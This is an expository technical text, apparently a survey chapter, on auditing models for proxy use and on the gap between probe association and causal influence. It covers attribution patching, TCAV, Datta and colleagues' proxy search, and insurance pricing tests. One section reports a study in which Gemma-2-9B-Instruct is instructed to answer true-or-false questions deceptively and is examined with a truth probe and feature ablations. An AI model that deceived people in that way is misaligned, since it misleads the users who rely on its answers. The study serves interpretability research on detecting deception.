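For an audit of decisions, flip rate is the easiest measure to interpret, because it counts the people who would get a different answer. But it depends on how many cases are close to the decision boundary, and an auditor who reports only flip rate would miss B. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports flip rate but treats the fractional fall in logit difference as its main measure.

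### Gradient approximations

Measuring influence exactly takes a separate run of the network for each replacement. With 10,000 components and 1,000 pairs of prompts, that is 10 million runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects from the gradient, which gives the slope of the output measure M with respect to each activation:

estimated change in M = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

The formula multiplies the change in each activation by the slope and adds up the results. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the slopes for all components. Barez and colleagues describe a version that scores every connection between components using only two ordinary runs and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

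The estimate is exact if M is a straight-line function of the activation, but it can be far off if M is curved. Suppose M is 1/(1 + e^−a), which is nearly flat at both ends, and a replacement moves *a* from 10 to −10. M falls from almost 1 to almost 0, but its slope at 10 is only 0.000045, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.0009. According to *AtP* (2024), gradient estimates missed many important components because attention saturates in this way.

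Gradient estimates can also fail when a component affects the output by two routes whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect is 2.0 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is −1.0, for a total of 1.0. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1.9, the estimated total is 0.1. *AtP* reduces such errors by setting the gradient to zero at one later layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation.

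Estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects and found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects the estimate by adding a term for the curvature of M:

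½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If M = a² and *a* moves from 1 to 3, the slope gives an estimate of 4, the curvature term adds another 4, and the total equals the true change of 8. The correction does not rescue the saturated example, however. The corrected estimate there is a fall of about 0.01, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point and the curvature is also tiny. *Whose Effect Is It?* still lists the adequacy of the first-order estimate as an open problem.

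An auditor can use gradients to choose which components to test, then measure their influence by replacing them. These tests will show whether the gradients overestimated the influence of any chosen component. To estimate how many influential components the gradients missed, the auditor also has to test a random sample of the remaining components.

### TCAV

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early method that combined association with influence. To test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier on the activations at one layer to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped pictures.

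The researcher then computes the directional derivative ∇M(a) · v for each picture of a zebra, where M is the logit for "zebra". This is the rate at which the logit would change if the activations moved slightly toward "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive.

A score far from 0.5 is not sufficient evidence of influence. If the layers after v are nearly linear, the gradient is similar for every zebra, so even a meaningless direction will have a score close to 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the vector many times with different random pictures and used a t-test to check whether the scores differed consistently from 0.5. As a further control, a researcher can train vectors to separate two sets of random pictures and check that these vectors fail the test, as they should.

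*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) later showed that concept vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, and that a vector for one concept can also respond to related concepts. A high TCAV score for "striped" might therefore reflect some other property that often occurs with stripes. The score also counts only signs, so a negligible positive effect counts as much as a large one. Because it uses gradients, it describes only the effect of small changes and can fail under saturation. TCAV is therefore weaker evidence of influence than removing or shifting the direction and running the network again.

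### Random controls and well-formed outputs

Almost any sufficiently large change to a network's activations will alter its output. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each ablation with one of random components of the same size. Tiwari and colleagues made this comparison in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both in a truth probe and in the model's gradients flipped 13% of its answers, compared with 1% for 16 random features.

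Removing the same number of features does not ensure a change of the same size, though. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive in any given case, so subtracting 16 random ones may hardly alter the activation vector, and the KL divergence after doing so was indeed close to zero. A stricter control would subtract a random vector of the same length as the one removed.

The auditor also has to check that the outputs are still well formed. Tiwari and colleagues counted a flip whenever the logit difference between "True" and "False" changed sign. A damaged model that answered every question with nonsense could produce flips under that rule, so they also measured the share of outputs that were "True" or "False", which stayed at 100%.

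An auditor can also check whether the intervention affects unrelated tasks. Barez and colleagues define "specificity" as the size of the effect on the target behavior divided by the sum of the effect sizes on all the behaviors tested, including the target. If an ablation lowers the logit difference by 3 on the target task and by 0.5 on each of two other tasks, its specificity is 3/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. The value depends on which other tasks the auditor includes.

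### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention meant to change Z may leave some of Z in place or change something else. Canby and colleagues measure both problems with "validation probes", which they train on different data from the probes used for the intervention. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changed other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity", the gap between a real task and a control task, is a different quantity.)

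For a yes/no property, the formulas are simple. If the intervention is meant to shift the property to its other value, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to that value afterward. If it is meant to remove the property, the probe should give each value a probability of 0.5, so

completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the probability that the probe gives to either value. If the probe still gives one value a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.4. For another yes/no property,

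selectivity = 1 − |p_after − p_before| / max(p_before, 1 − p_before)

If the probability of that property falls from 0.9 to 0.72, selectivity is 1 − 0.18/0.9, or 0.8. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into "reliability", their harmonic mean, which is 0.53 in this example. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing gets a low reliability despite its perfect selectivity.

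They tested the methods on BERT, a 2018 language model, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The model had to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and the other property was whether the nearby noun ("keys") was. The table gives results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM makes a small change to the activations, chosen to change a nonlinear probe's prediction the most. RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal hides the property from linear probes.

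| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Shift to the other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Shift to the other value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Remove the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same probes but differed greatly in completeness. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because an English noun must be either singular or plural. AlterRep shifts the property, which produces activations like those for a real sentence, while INLP removes it, which produces activations unlike any in the validation probe's training data. INLP's low score may therefore partly reflect the probe's response to unfamiliar activations.

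These scores affect what an auditor can conclude. If the output does not change after an intervention with a completeness of 0.33, the model may still be using what remains of the property. If the output changes after an intervention with a selectivity of 0.40, the cause may be a change to a different property. Selectivity also covers only the properties the auditor tested.

The best method also depends on the layer. The nonlinear methods, including FGSM, were the most reliable in BERT's first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It compares its own method with three existing ones, all of which shift the property instead of removing it.

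## Finding parts of a model that pass both tests

Datta and colleagues make their definition of proxy use precise by adding two thresholds. A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use of a target variable Z if its program splits into one piece that computes a quantity U and a remainder that takes U as an extra input, and

- the association between U and Z is at least ε, the association threshold, and
- the influence of U on the output is at least δ, the influence threshold.

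The two pieces must recombine into the original program, so U is always the result of some expression in the program's text. The strictest version sets ε to 1 and accepts any influence above zero.

The two models in the running example have three parts each, because the whole model also counts as a part:

| Model | Part | Association with Z | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| U AND V | U | 0.16 | 0.15 |
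| U AND V | V | 0 | 0.21 |
| U AND V | Whole model | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| U XOR V | U | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| U XOR V | V | 0 | 0.50 |
| U XOR V | Whole model | 0 | 0.50 |

If both thresholds are 0.1, U is the only part of either model that passes both tests, so an auditor who tested only the whole models would find nothing that passes.

### Why input-output behavior is not enough

It would be simpler to define proxy use by a model's inputs and outputs alone, so that two programs that always give the same answers get the same verdict. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can meet four conditions that all seem reasonable:

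- **Explicit use.** If Z is an input and changing it can change the output, the model has proxy use of Z.
- **Preprocessing.** Suppose a model has proxy use of Z, and one of its inputs can always be worked out from the others. If the model computes that input for itself, it still has proxy use of Z.
- **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- **Independence.** If the inputs, taken together, are independent of Z, the model does not have proxy use of Z.

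The preprocessing condition is what makes a retailer who infers pregnancy perfectly from purchases equivalent to one who reads it from medical records.

The proof uses the two independent fair coins from earlier, A and Z, and a third variable, B = A XOR Z. B is independent of Z, but A and Z together determine it.

1. Start with a model that receives B and Z and returns B XOR Z. Changing Z changes the output, so by explicit use the model has proxy use of Z.
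2. Add A as an input that the model ignores. By the dummy condition, the model still has proxy use of Z.
3. Since B always equals A XOR Z, let the model compute B for itself. It now returns (A XOR Z) XOR Z and, by preprocessing, still has proxy use of Z.
4. This output equals A whatever the value of Z. Z therefore never affects it, and the dummy condition allows us to remove Z. The model now receives A and returns A, and it must still have proxy use of Z.
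5. But A is independent of Z, so by independence the model does not have proxy use of Z, which is a contradiction.

One response would be to drop a condition. For example, someone could deny that the model in step 1 uses Z, because its output is independent of Z. They would then also have to deny that the masked retailer's model uses pregnancy, because the two models have the same structure, with Z as pregnancy and B as engagement.

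Datta and colleagues instead restate the conditions for programs. The dummy condition then covers only inputs that do not appear in the program's text. Z does appear in (A XOR Z) XOR Z, so step 4 fails and there is no contradiction. Their definition meets all four restated conditions.

### What the dependence on program text costs

The disadvantage is that rewriting a model can change the verdict without changing any output. The masked retailer's program contains the condition "bought vitamins or lotion", which has an association of 1 with pregnancy and an influence of 0.5. Suppose half of all customers are highly engaged, and a programmer rewrites the model to check one product at a time:

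- If the customer bought vitamins, show the baby advertisement only if the customer is highly engaged.
- Otherwise, if the customer bought lotion, do the same.
- Otherwise, show the baby advertisement only if the customer is not highly engaged.

Every customer sees the same advertisement as before, but no single expression now identifies pregnant customers. The conditions "bought vitamins" and "bought lotion" each have an association of 0.21 and an influence of 0.31. The larger expressions all end in a choice that depends on engagement, so their results are independent of pregnancy.

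With more products, each condition's association and influence shrink. If the shop sells 100 equally popular products, 50 of which only pregnant customers buy, each condition has an association of 0.009 and an influence of 0.015. With both thresholds at 0.1, an auditor would find a perfect proxy in the original program and none in the rewritten one.

In their companion paper on discrimination, Datta and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can defeat the definition, and they assume that the audited company cooperates. But common tree-learning programs could produce the rewritten form even when nobody is trying to hide anything, because they test one input at each branch.

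*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a related result for models written as logical rules. If background knowledge makes one variable a proxy for a protected one, two decision processes can be equivalent given that knowledge even though one of them is biased by the paper's definition. An auditor who saw only decisions about realistic cases could not tell which of the two a company was using.

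Datta and colleagues treat a sum as the same expression even if its terms are rewritten in a different order, so x₁ + x₃ is a part of x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

### The search

The detection algorithm first translates the model into a small programming language with numbers, variables, arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else statements. Datta and colleagues give the example of a program that returns 1 if x + y ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. It has eight parts: x, y, x + y, the condition, the whole program and three constants. The constants cannot be associated with anything, which leaves five parts to test.

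For each part, the algorithm runs these steps:

1. Find every place where the expression appears. If there are several, consider each possible set of them.
2. Compute the expression for every case in the dataset and measure its association with Z.
3. Measure its influence by random replacement in those places.
4. Report the expression if both measures reach their thresholds.

The algorithm checks every part of the model, so it finds all the parts that meet the definition. According to the companion paper, the definition does not include every kind of indirect discrimination, so the algorithm can miss some.

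The search returns a list of expressions, and a person then has to judge whether each one is acceptable. In a model that predicted which students would get poor grades, the search found that a test for short study time was a proxy for alcohol use. Datta and colleagues considered this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They were more concerned about a model for targeting contraceptive advertisements, trained on a 1987 survey of Indonesian women, in which a test for low education was a proxy for religion.

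Parts of a model can also reveal more than the whole model. The companion paper examines the New Haven, Connecticut, fire department's rule for promotion eligibility, which led to the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The whole rule had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. These differences are small, but the branches made the issue easier to see because everyone who qualified under the lieutenant branch was from the non-minority group.

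### Cost and blind spots

The number of parts depends on the type of model. A decision tree has roughly as many parts as it has branches and conditions, so the search is practical. In a linear model, every subset of the terms is a part, so a model with 90 inputs has about 10²⁷ parts.

Measuring influence is the slower step because, in the worst case, it requires comparing every pair of cases. Datta and colleagues save time by skipping it for parts with too little association. In their tests, running time grew linearly with dataset size for decision trees and random forests, but quadratically for logistic regression. A neural network can be translated into the same language, but they say the resulting program would be prohibitively large.

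Changing a branch of a tree can affect only the cases that reach it, so the branch's influence cannot exceed the share of cases that do. If each condition splits the cases evenly, an eighth of them reach each branch three levels below the root, and a sixteenth reach each branch four levels below. With an influence threshold of 0.1, the auditor can ignore everything from the fourth level down, except for expressions that appear in several places.

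But the same limit means that a tree could use a different stand-in for religion in each of its 16 fourth-level branches, and together these could affect every decision without any one of them reaching the threshold. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that many weak parts can go undetected in this way.

The rewritten retailer has the same problem. If an auditor treated its 50 product conditions as one part, that part would have an association of 0.26 and an influence of 0.5, well above both thresholds. But it is hard to know which conditions to group, because 50 conditions can form about 10¹⁵ sets.

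### Income predictions from census data

Datta and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset, which contains about 48,000 records from the US census. They imagined a financial company that wants to advertise to people with high incomes but does not want its model to infer marital status. They left marital status out of the training data, trained a decision tree to predict income, and searched the tree for proxies for marital status.

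The search found a strong proxy based on an input called "relationship", a more detailed version of marital status. Removing that input and training the model again produced a tree with another proxy, which combined three conditions: age at most 31, sex coded as 0, and capital losses of at most $1,882.50. Its association and influence were both 0.1.

Removing an input can therefore lead the training algorithm to build a replacement from other inputs. A company could remove age, sex and capital losses as well, but that might make the model less accurate. Datta and colleagues instead repaired the tree by replacing small parts with constants.

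Their repair algorithm starts with a part that someone has judged unacceptable. It considers replacing that part, any expression inside it or, if the part is a condition, anything in the two branches that follow. For each candidate, it finds the constant that preserves the most accuracy. In a tree, this is the most common answer among the training cases that reach that point. It then discards any replacement that leaves both measures above their thresholds, makes the most accurate one that remains, and searches the model again. The process always ends, because replacing the whole part with a constant always works and every replacement makes the program smaller.

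The repaired tree had no parts above the chosen thresholds, and most of it was unchanged. However, a repair can meet the thresholds without removing the proxy. In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues repeated the exercise with gender as the target. The tree's first condition tested the relationship input, which often reveals gender because its values include "husband" and "wife". The repair replaced a later test of education with a constant, which greatly reduced the first condition's influence, but the tree still used that condition.

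To measure how many predictions a repair changes, Datta and colleagues inserted a perfect proxy for alcohol use at random positions in a tree that predicted students' grades. The search found it every time, as the completeness proof guarantees. The share of students whose predictions changed after the repair was roughly proportional to the proxy's influence, so removing a weak proxy changed few predictions. But they inserted each proxy as a single block, so the experiment does not show how the method performs when a proxy is spread across a model.

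### Linear regression

Yeom and colleagues adapt the definition to linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

The parts of the model are the components described earlier, each of which is a sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

in which each α, the share of a term, is between 0 and 1. The association measure is squared correlation, and influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of Ŷ.

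Partial shares are important because the strongest proxy may include only part of a term. Suppose Z and W are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A model returns X₁ + X₂, where X₁ = Z + W and X₂ = −2W. The association with Z is 0.5 for X₁, 0 for X₂, and 0.5 for their sum, Z − W. But X₁ plus half of X₂ equals Z, so this component has an association of 1. Its influence is 0.5.

This version of the definition depends only on the model's coefficients, not on how the program is written. By the impossibility theorem, it must therefore violate one of the four conditions, and it violates preprocessing. Suppose A and Z are independent and an input B always equals A + Z. The model B − Z contains the component −Z, which is a perfect proxy. If the model instead computes B from A and Z, it becomes A + Z − Z. The coefficient of Z is then zero, so the definition no longer finds any proxy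 use.

#### The search as a geometry problem

There are infinitely many components, so an auditor cannot test them one by one. In the earlier picture of variables as arrows, a component's influence is proportional to the square of its arrow's length, and its association with Z depends only on the angle between their arrows. Components with an association of at least ε have arrows inside a cone around Z's arrow, or inside the opposite cone if the correlation is negative. Each cone extends 77 degrees from its center line if ε is 0.05, and 23 degrees if ε is 0.85.

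The condition for the cone comes from the definition of association. If SD is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), an association of at least ε means that

Cov(P,Z)² ≥ ε × SD(P)² × SD(Z)²

Taking square roots and rearranging gives

SD(P) ≤ s × Cov(P,Z) / (√ε × SD(Z))

where s is 1 for a positive correlation and −1 for a negative one.

The exact problem is to find, for each of the two values of s, the component with the largest variance that meets this condition. The model has proxy use if and only if either solution has an influence of at least δ. Solving these two optimization problems replaces the search through every subset.

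The difficulty is that maximizing a variance can produce several local peaks, and a standard solver may stop at the wrong one. Yeom and colleagues therefore also use an approximate problem, which maximizes

α₁SD(β₁X₁) + … + αₙSD(βₙXₙ)

under the same conditions. Standard solvers can handle this quickly because it is a straight-line function of the α's. It is never less than SD(P), because the standard deviation of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations. If even this overestimate is too small to reach the influence threshold, the model has no proxies. If it is large enough, the model may or may not have one.

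The overestimate is worst when terms offset each other. In the earlier insurance example, the age term has a standard deviation of 2 and the experience term has one of 1, so the estimated standard deviation of the whole premium is 3. That gives a variance of 9, while the true variance is 2.

#### Exempt variables

Under the exemption rule of Yeom and colleagues, a proxy that includes a justified input, X₁, is acceptable if it meets two conditions:

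- Without the X₁ term, it is no longer a proxy.
- Its association with Z is less than that of X₁ alone plus a small tolerance.

The second condition is necessary because an input that seems harmless can combine with the exempt input to form a stronger proxy. Suppose X₁ is exempt and X₂ is independent of Z, but X₁ + X₂ equals Z exactly. Removing X₁ leaves only X₂, which is not a proxy, so X₁ + X₂ would be exempt under the first condition alone, even though it is a perfect proxy.

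To find proxies that are not exempt, the auditor runs the search twice more. In one search, the auditor sets the share of X₁ to zero. In the other, the auditor keeps X₁ but raises the association threshold to X₁'s association plus the tolerance, if that sum is higher than ε.

### Chicago's risk scores

The Chicago Police Department used a model called the Strategic Subject List to estimate a person's risk of being a victim or perpetrator of a shooting. It had eight inputs, including age, previous arrests for violent offenses and gang membership. Its creator said it avoided variables that could lead to discrimination.

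Yeom and colleagues did not have the model, so they trained a linear regression to reproduce its scores from the same inputs. The regression explained about 80% of the variance in the scores. They then searched it for proxies for race, using the records of 290,085 people who were listed as Black or white and had no missing data.

| Association threshold | Largest influence found by the exact problem | Upper limit from the approximate problem |
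|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8816 | 1.6933 |
| 0.02 | 0.2263 | 0.6683 |
| 0.03 | 0.1090 | 0.3820 |
| 0.04 | 0.0427 | 0.1432 |
| 0.05 | 0.0065 | 0.0270 |
| 0.06 | 0.0028 | 0.0085 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

The influential components were only weakly associated with race, and the components most associated with race had little influence. The solver for the exact problem stopped early at thresholds of 0.04 and 0.05, so the influences it reported there may be too low. At 0.05, solving the approximate problem gave a component with an influence of 0.0080, higher than the exact problem's 0.0065. At 0.04, the results show only that the largest influence is between 0.043 and 0.143.

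Gang membership was the input most strongly associated with race. When Yeom and colleagues exempted it, every remaining proxy had an association with race below 0.033. Most of the proxy use therefore came from one input, and people have to decide whether using it is justified.

These results support the creator's claim, but they describe only the imitation. The 20% of the variance that the imitation did not reproduce could include some further use of race.

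### Predicting crime rates

The Communities and Crime dataset gave very different results. It combines census and crime data for 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict each community's violent crime rate from 90 inputs, after removing those that measured race directly. The target variable was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents.

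One component, which used 58 of the 90 inputs, had an association of 0.85 with this variable and an influence of 0.34. The best single input had an association of 0.73, so an auditor who checked inputs one at a time would have underestimated how closely the model could track race.

Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, because the rest of the model canceled most of its variation. This is common when a regression has many overlapping inputs, since near-copies can receive large coefficients with opposite signs. Replacing the component while leaving the rest unchanged would also create communities unlike any in the data. An influence of 14.5 therefore does not mean that race matters 14.5 times as much as everything else in the model.

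Exempting any one input made little difference because other inputs could take its place. Yeom and colleagues leave exempting several inputs at once to future work.

They also report that the association with race rose from 0.48 for the actual crime rate to 0.65 for the model's predictions, and conclude that the model amplifies bias. But part of this rise may occur simply because predictions leave out the random variation in the outcome, which can make them more strongly correlated with race. If the inputs can reproduce the race variable, the association for a least-squares model equals the association for the outcome divided by the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. A model that explained 74% of the variance would therefore show the same rise.

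### Newer tests in lending and insurance

Recent work has mostly moved away from searching the steps of a program. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test for individual inputs to lending models. The test looks for the range of values in which members of a protected group are most concentrated, rather than averaging over the whole population. It would flag the vitamin that only pregnant women buy, even if only 1% of customers buy it. Sharma adjusts the threshold to the size of the group so that small and large groups require the same strength of evidence.

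This test measures association without checking whether the model relies on the input. It also examines one input at a time, so it could miss a proxy like the one in the census model, which combined age, sex and capital losses. If an input fails, Sharma suggests adjusting it instead of removing it. A second model uses the inputs that passed to learn a correction, which is meant to make the failed input less revealing while changing it as little as possible.

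*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a regression-based test that Colorado's insurance regulator has drafted. The insurer fits one model of the outcome with race included and one without it, then compares the coefficients of its non-traditional variables. A shift in a variable's coefficient is evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. The US Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to study credit-based insurance scores.

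A simple case shows what the shift measures. Suppose the outcome is βX + γZ plus unrelated noise. If the regression leaves out Z, the coefficient of X changes from β to

β + γ × Cov(X,Z) / Var(X)

The coefficient therefore shifts only if X is correlated with Z and Z helps predict the outcome beyond what X explains. The shift does not depend on how much X influences the price. A variable could be closely associated with race and largely determine the price, yet pass the test because race does not improve the prediction of the outcome once that variable is included.

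Other researchers define proxy discrimination in terms of the price itself. Suppose men with a certain driving record cost an insurer $200 a year on average and women with the same record cost $100. Half of all customers are men, but 80% of customers with this record are men. An insurer that ignores sex and charges the average cost for the record will charge $180. If it instead weights the two costs by the shares of men and women among all customers, it will charge $150. The extra $30 comes from using the driving record to infer sex.

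Actuaries call a price like the $150 one discrimination-free. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) compares this kind of price with one designed to have no sensitivity to the protected variable. In its example, the insensitive price rises with the policyholder's riskiness and eventually exceeds the price based on men's expected costs, although men are the riskier group. Removing sensitivity to sex therefore does not guarantee a price between the men's and women's prices.

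Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, aim to measure the size of such effects. According to Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, the paper's main measure is zero if and only if a pricing model avoids proxy discrimination.

Price-based definitions like these do not depend on how someone writes the program, so splitting one condition into 50 would not hide anything. But they require good estimates of each group's expected costs, and they don't identify which step in the model is responsible. The search by Datta and colleagues does identify the step whenever a single one is responsible.

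## Where the two measures disagree in neural networks

An auditor can train a probe on a network's activations, then change those activations and see whether the output changes. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues developed this comparison into a method called amnesic probing. According to Barez and colleagues, the method uses INLP to remove the directions that linear probes use to detect a property, then measures how the model's behavior changes. Tiwari and colleagues report that it showed a probe's accuracy need not match the property's importance to the task. Also in 2021, Venkatesh and colleagues studied information flows inside networks as targets for intervention and found cases where association could guide intervention.

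### A truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct

Tiwari and colleagues compared the two measures feature by feature in the model that they had instructed to answer deceptively. They started with an existing truth probe, a direction w in the activations at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. If dᵢ is the direction of a feature in the sparse autoencoder and fᵢ is its strength in the current case, the probe's score for an activation vector a is approximately

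w · a ≈ Σ fᵢ × (w · dᵢ)

They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked the features by the gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference between "True" and "False" changes as fᵢ changes.

Seven features appeared in the top 50 of both rankings. Two random lists of 50 would share 0.15 features on average, so the overlap is well above chance. Still, most of the features that align best with the probe are not among the 50 that the output is most sensitive to.

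Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, compared with 1% for random features. Removing 54 such features flipped 27%, while removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%. The probe's score showed the opposite pattern, changing by 24% when the probe-only features were removed and by 5% when the shared ones were removed.

The comparison favors the shared features, however, because they were selected partly by the gradient ranking, which uses the same logit difference that determines whether an answer has flipped. The gap was also narrower when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of their 1,600 statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers (about 98 of 800) and the probe-only features flipped 8.5% (about 68).

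The answers that changed also mostly changed in the same direction. In one run, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Pushing every answer toward "False" by the same amount could produce this pattern even if the model did not use the difference between true and false statements. Setting the features to their average strengths instead of zero would help rule this out.

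Ranking by w · dᵢ also does not account for how strongly a feature is active. A feature with w · dᵢ = 1 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.1 to the probe's score, while one with w · dᵢ = 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also trained a selection method that uses both numbers but not the model's output. The table gives averages over five runs, with 16 features removed each time.

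| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe and strength | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found an influential direction. Removing 16 features chosen without looking at the output had almost the same effect. The disagreement came mainly from using alignment alone to decide which features mattered.

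### Five causes and three tests

When a probe succeeds on a quantity Z that appears to have no influence on the output, the network may not use the information, other copies may make up for the one the auditor changed, or the probe may be reading something correlated with Z. When Z appears to influence the output but a probe fails on it, the intervention may have damaged the network, or the network may carry Z in a form the probe cannot read.

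Three tests together can separate any two of these causes:

| Cause | Is the same probe still accurate when only Z changes in the inputs? | Does the answer change if the quantity takes its value from a case with a different Z? | Does it change if the value comes from a case with the same Z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused information | Yes | No | No |
| Redundant copies | Yes | Only after replacing other copies too | No |
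| Probe reads a correlate | No | No | No |
| Intervention damages the network | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Probe cannot read the form | No | Yes | No |

The two replacement tests should use cases that are as similar as possible apart from Z, since the quantity may also carry other information that affects the answer.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, uses the term "strong decodability" for cases where a probe succeeds without retraining after the researcher alters the inputs that determine Z. Success on new cases from the training distribution is only "weak decodability". For example, a probe for how much of a task a robot has finished might be reading elapsed time. It would do well on ordinary recordings but fail if the robot stood still for a minute.

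### Unused information and redundant copies

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black rectangles and squares, which it did with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each one. A separate summary token collects information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token.

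They then made pairs of images that differed in the number of objects. For example, one image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A. They copied the token for A from the model's run on the first image into its run on the second. In the middle layers, this changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, even though A is in both images. They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token.

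| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Summary | Middle | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Summary | Final | Yes | Yes |

In the final layers, the model appears not to use the count carried by the object tokens. Patching the summary token alone in those layers changes the prediction, although the object tokens still carry the old count. If the object tokens were a working backup, the prediction should have stayed the same.

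For the summary token in the middle layers, by contrast, Huang and Chang suggest that the network may still be copying in information from the object tokens, which would overwrite the patched value. Patching the summary and object tokens together would test this. They checked 20 image pairs in a single model and call their explanation preliminary.

A language model can also fail to use information it has. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign a word to one name, such as "KEY1 = [apple]", and then a word to another, such as "KEY2 = [banana]". Filler text follows each assignment, and the prompt ends with a question about the first name. A harder version assigns several words in turn to the same name and asks for the first. There were about 50 possible words, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

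They then looked only at trials where Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, chose a wrong word from the list, and trained a linear probe on the model's last layer to identify the right word.

| Task | Length of filler (tokens) | Model's accuracy on all trials | Probe's accuracy on wrong-word trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two names | 512 | 0% | 39.0% |
| One name, several words | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
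| One name, several words | 512 | 0% | 12.4% |

The 74% result is the best of the four, but all four are well above chance. In the case that gave 74%, a probe on a middle layer was right only 8% of the time, so the right word became much easier to read later in the network.

Karim and colleagues define "routing efficiency" as the mutual information between the right word and the model's choice, divided by the mutual information between the right word and the last layer. They estimate both from error rates. If there are M equally likely words and the error rate is e, Fano's inequality gives

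mutual information ≥ log M − h(e) − e × log(M − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes/no variable that is yes with probability e. In the best case, this gives at least 0.45 nats for the model's choices. Putting the probe's accuracy into the same formula gives 2.32 nats, which Karim and colleagues treat as a rough guide because it covers only the trials that the model got wrong.

Comparing these two numbers does not prove that the model lost information, because Fano's inequality gives only a minimum for the mutual information. A model that always answered with the word after the right one on the list would have an error rate of 100%, but its answers would determine the right word exactly. An auditor would need to estimate the mutual information from the full table of right words and the model's answers.

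Further experiments support the explanation that the model fails to use the word. Copying late attention outputs from successful runs into failed ones tended to restore the right answer, while copying the outputs of late MLPs (the layers that process each token separately) tended to make it worse. With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score on the two-name task from 0 to 399 out of 400. But neither experiment changed the direction the probe used. Strengthening that direction on failed trials would test whether the word it encodes can still affect the output.

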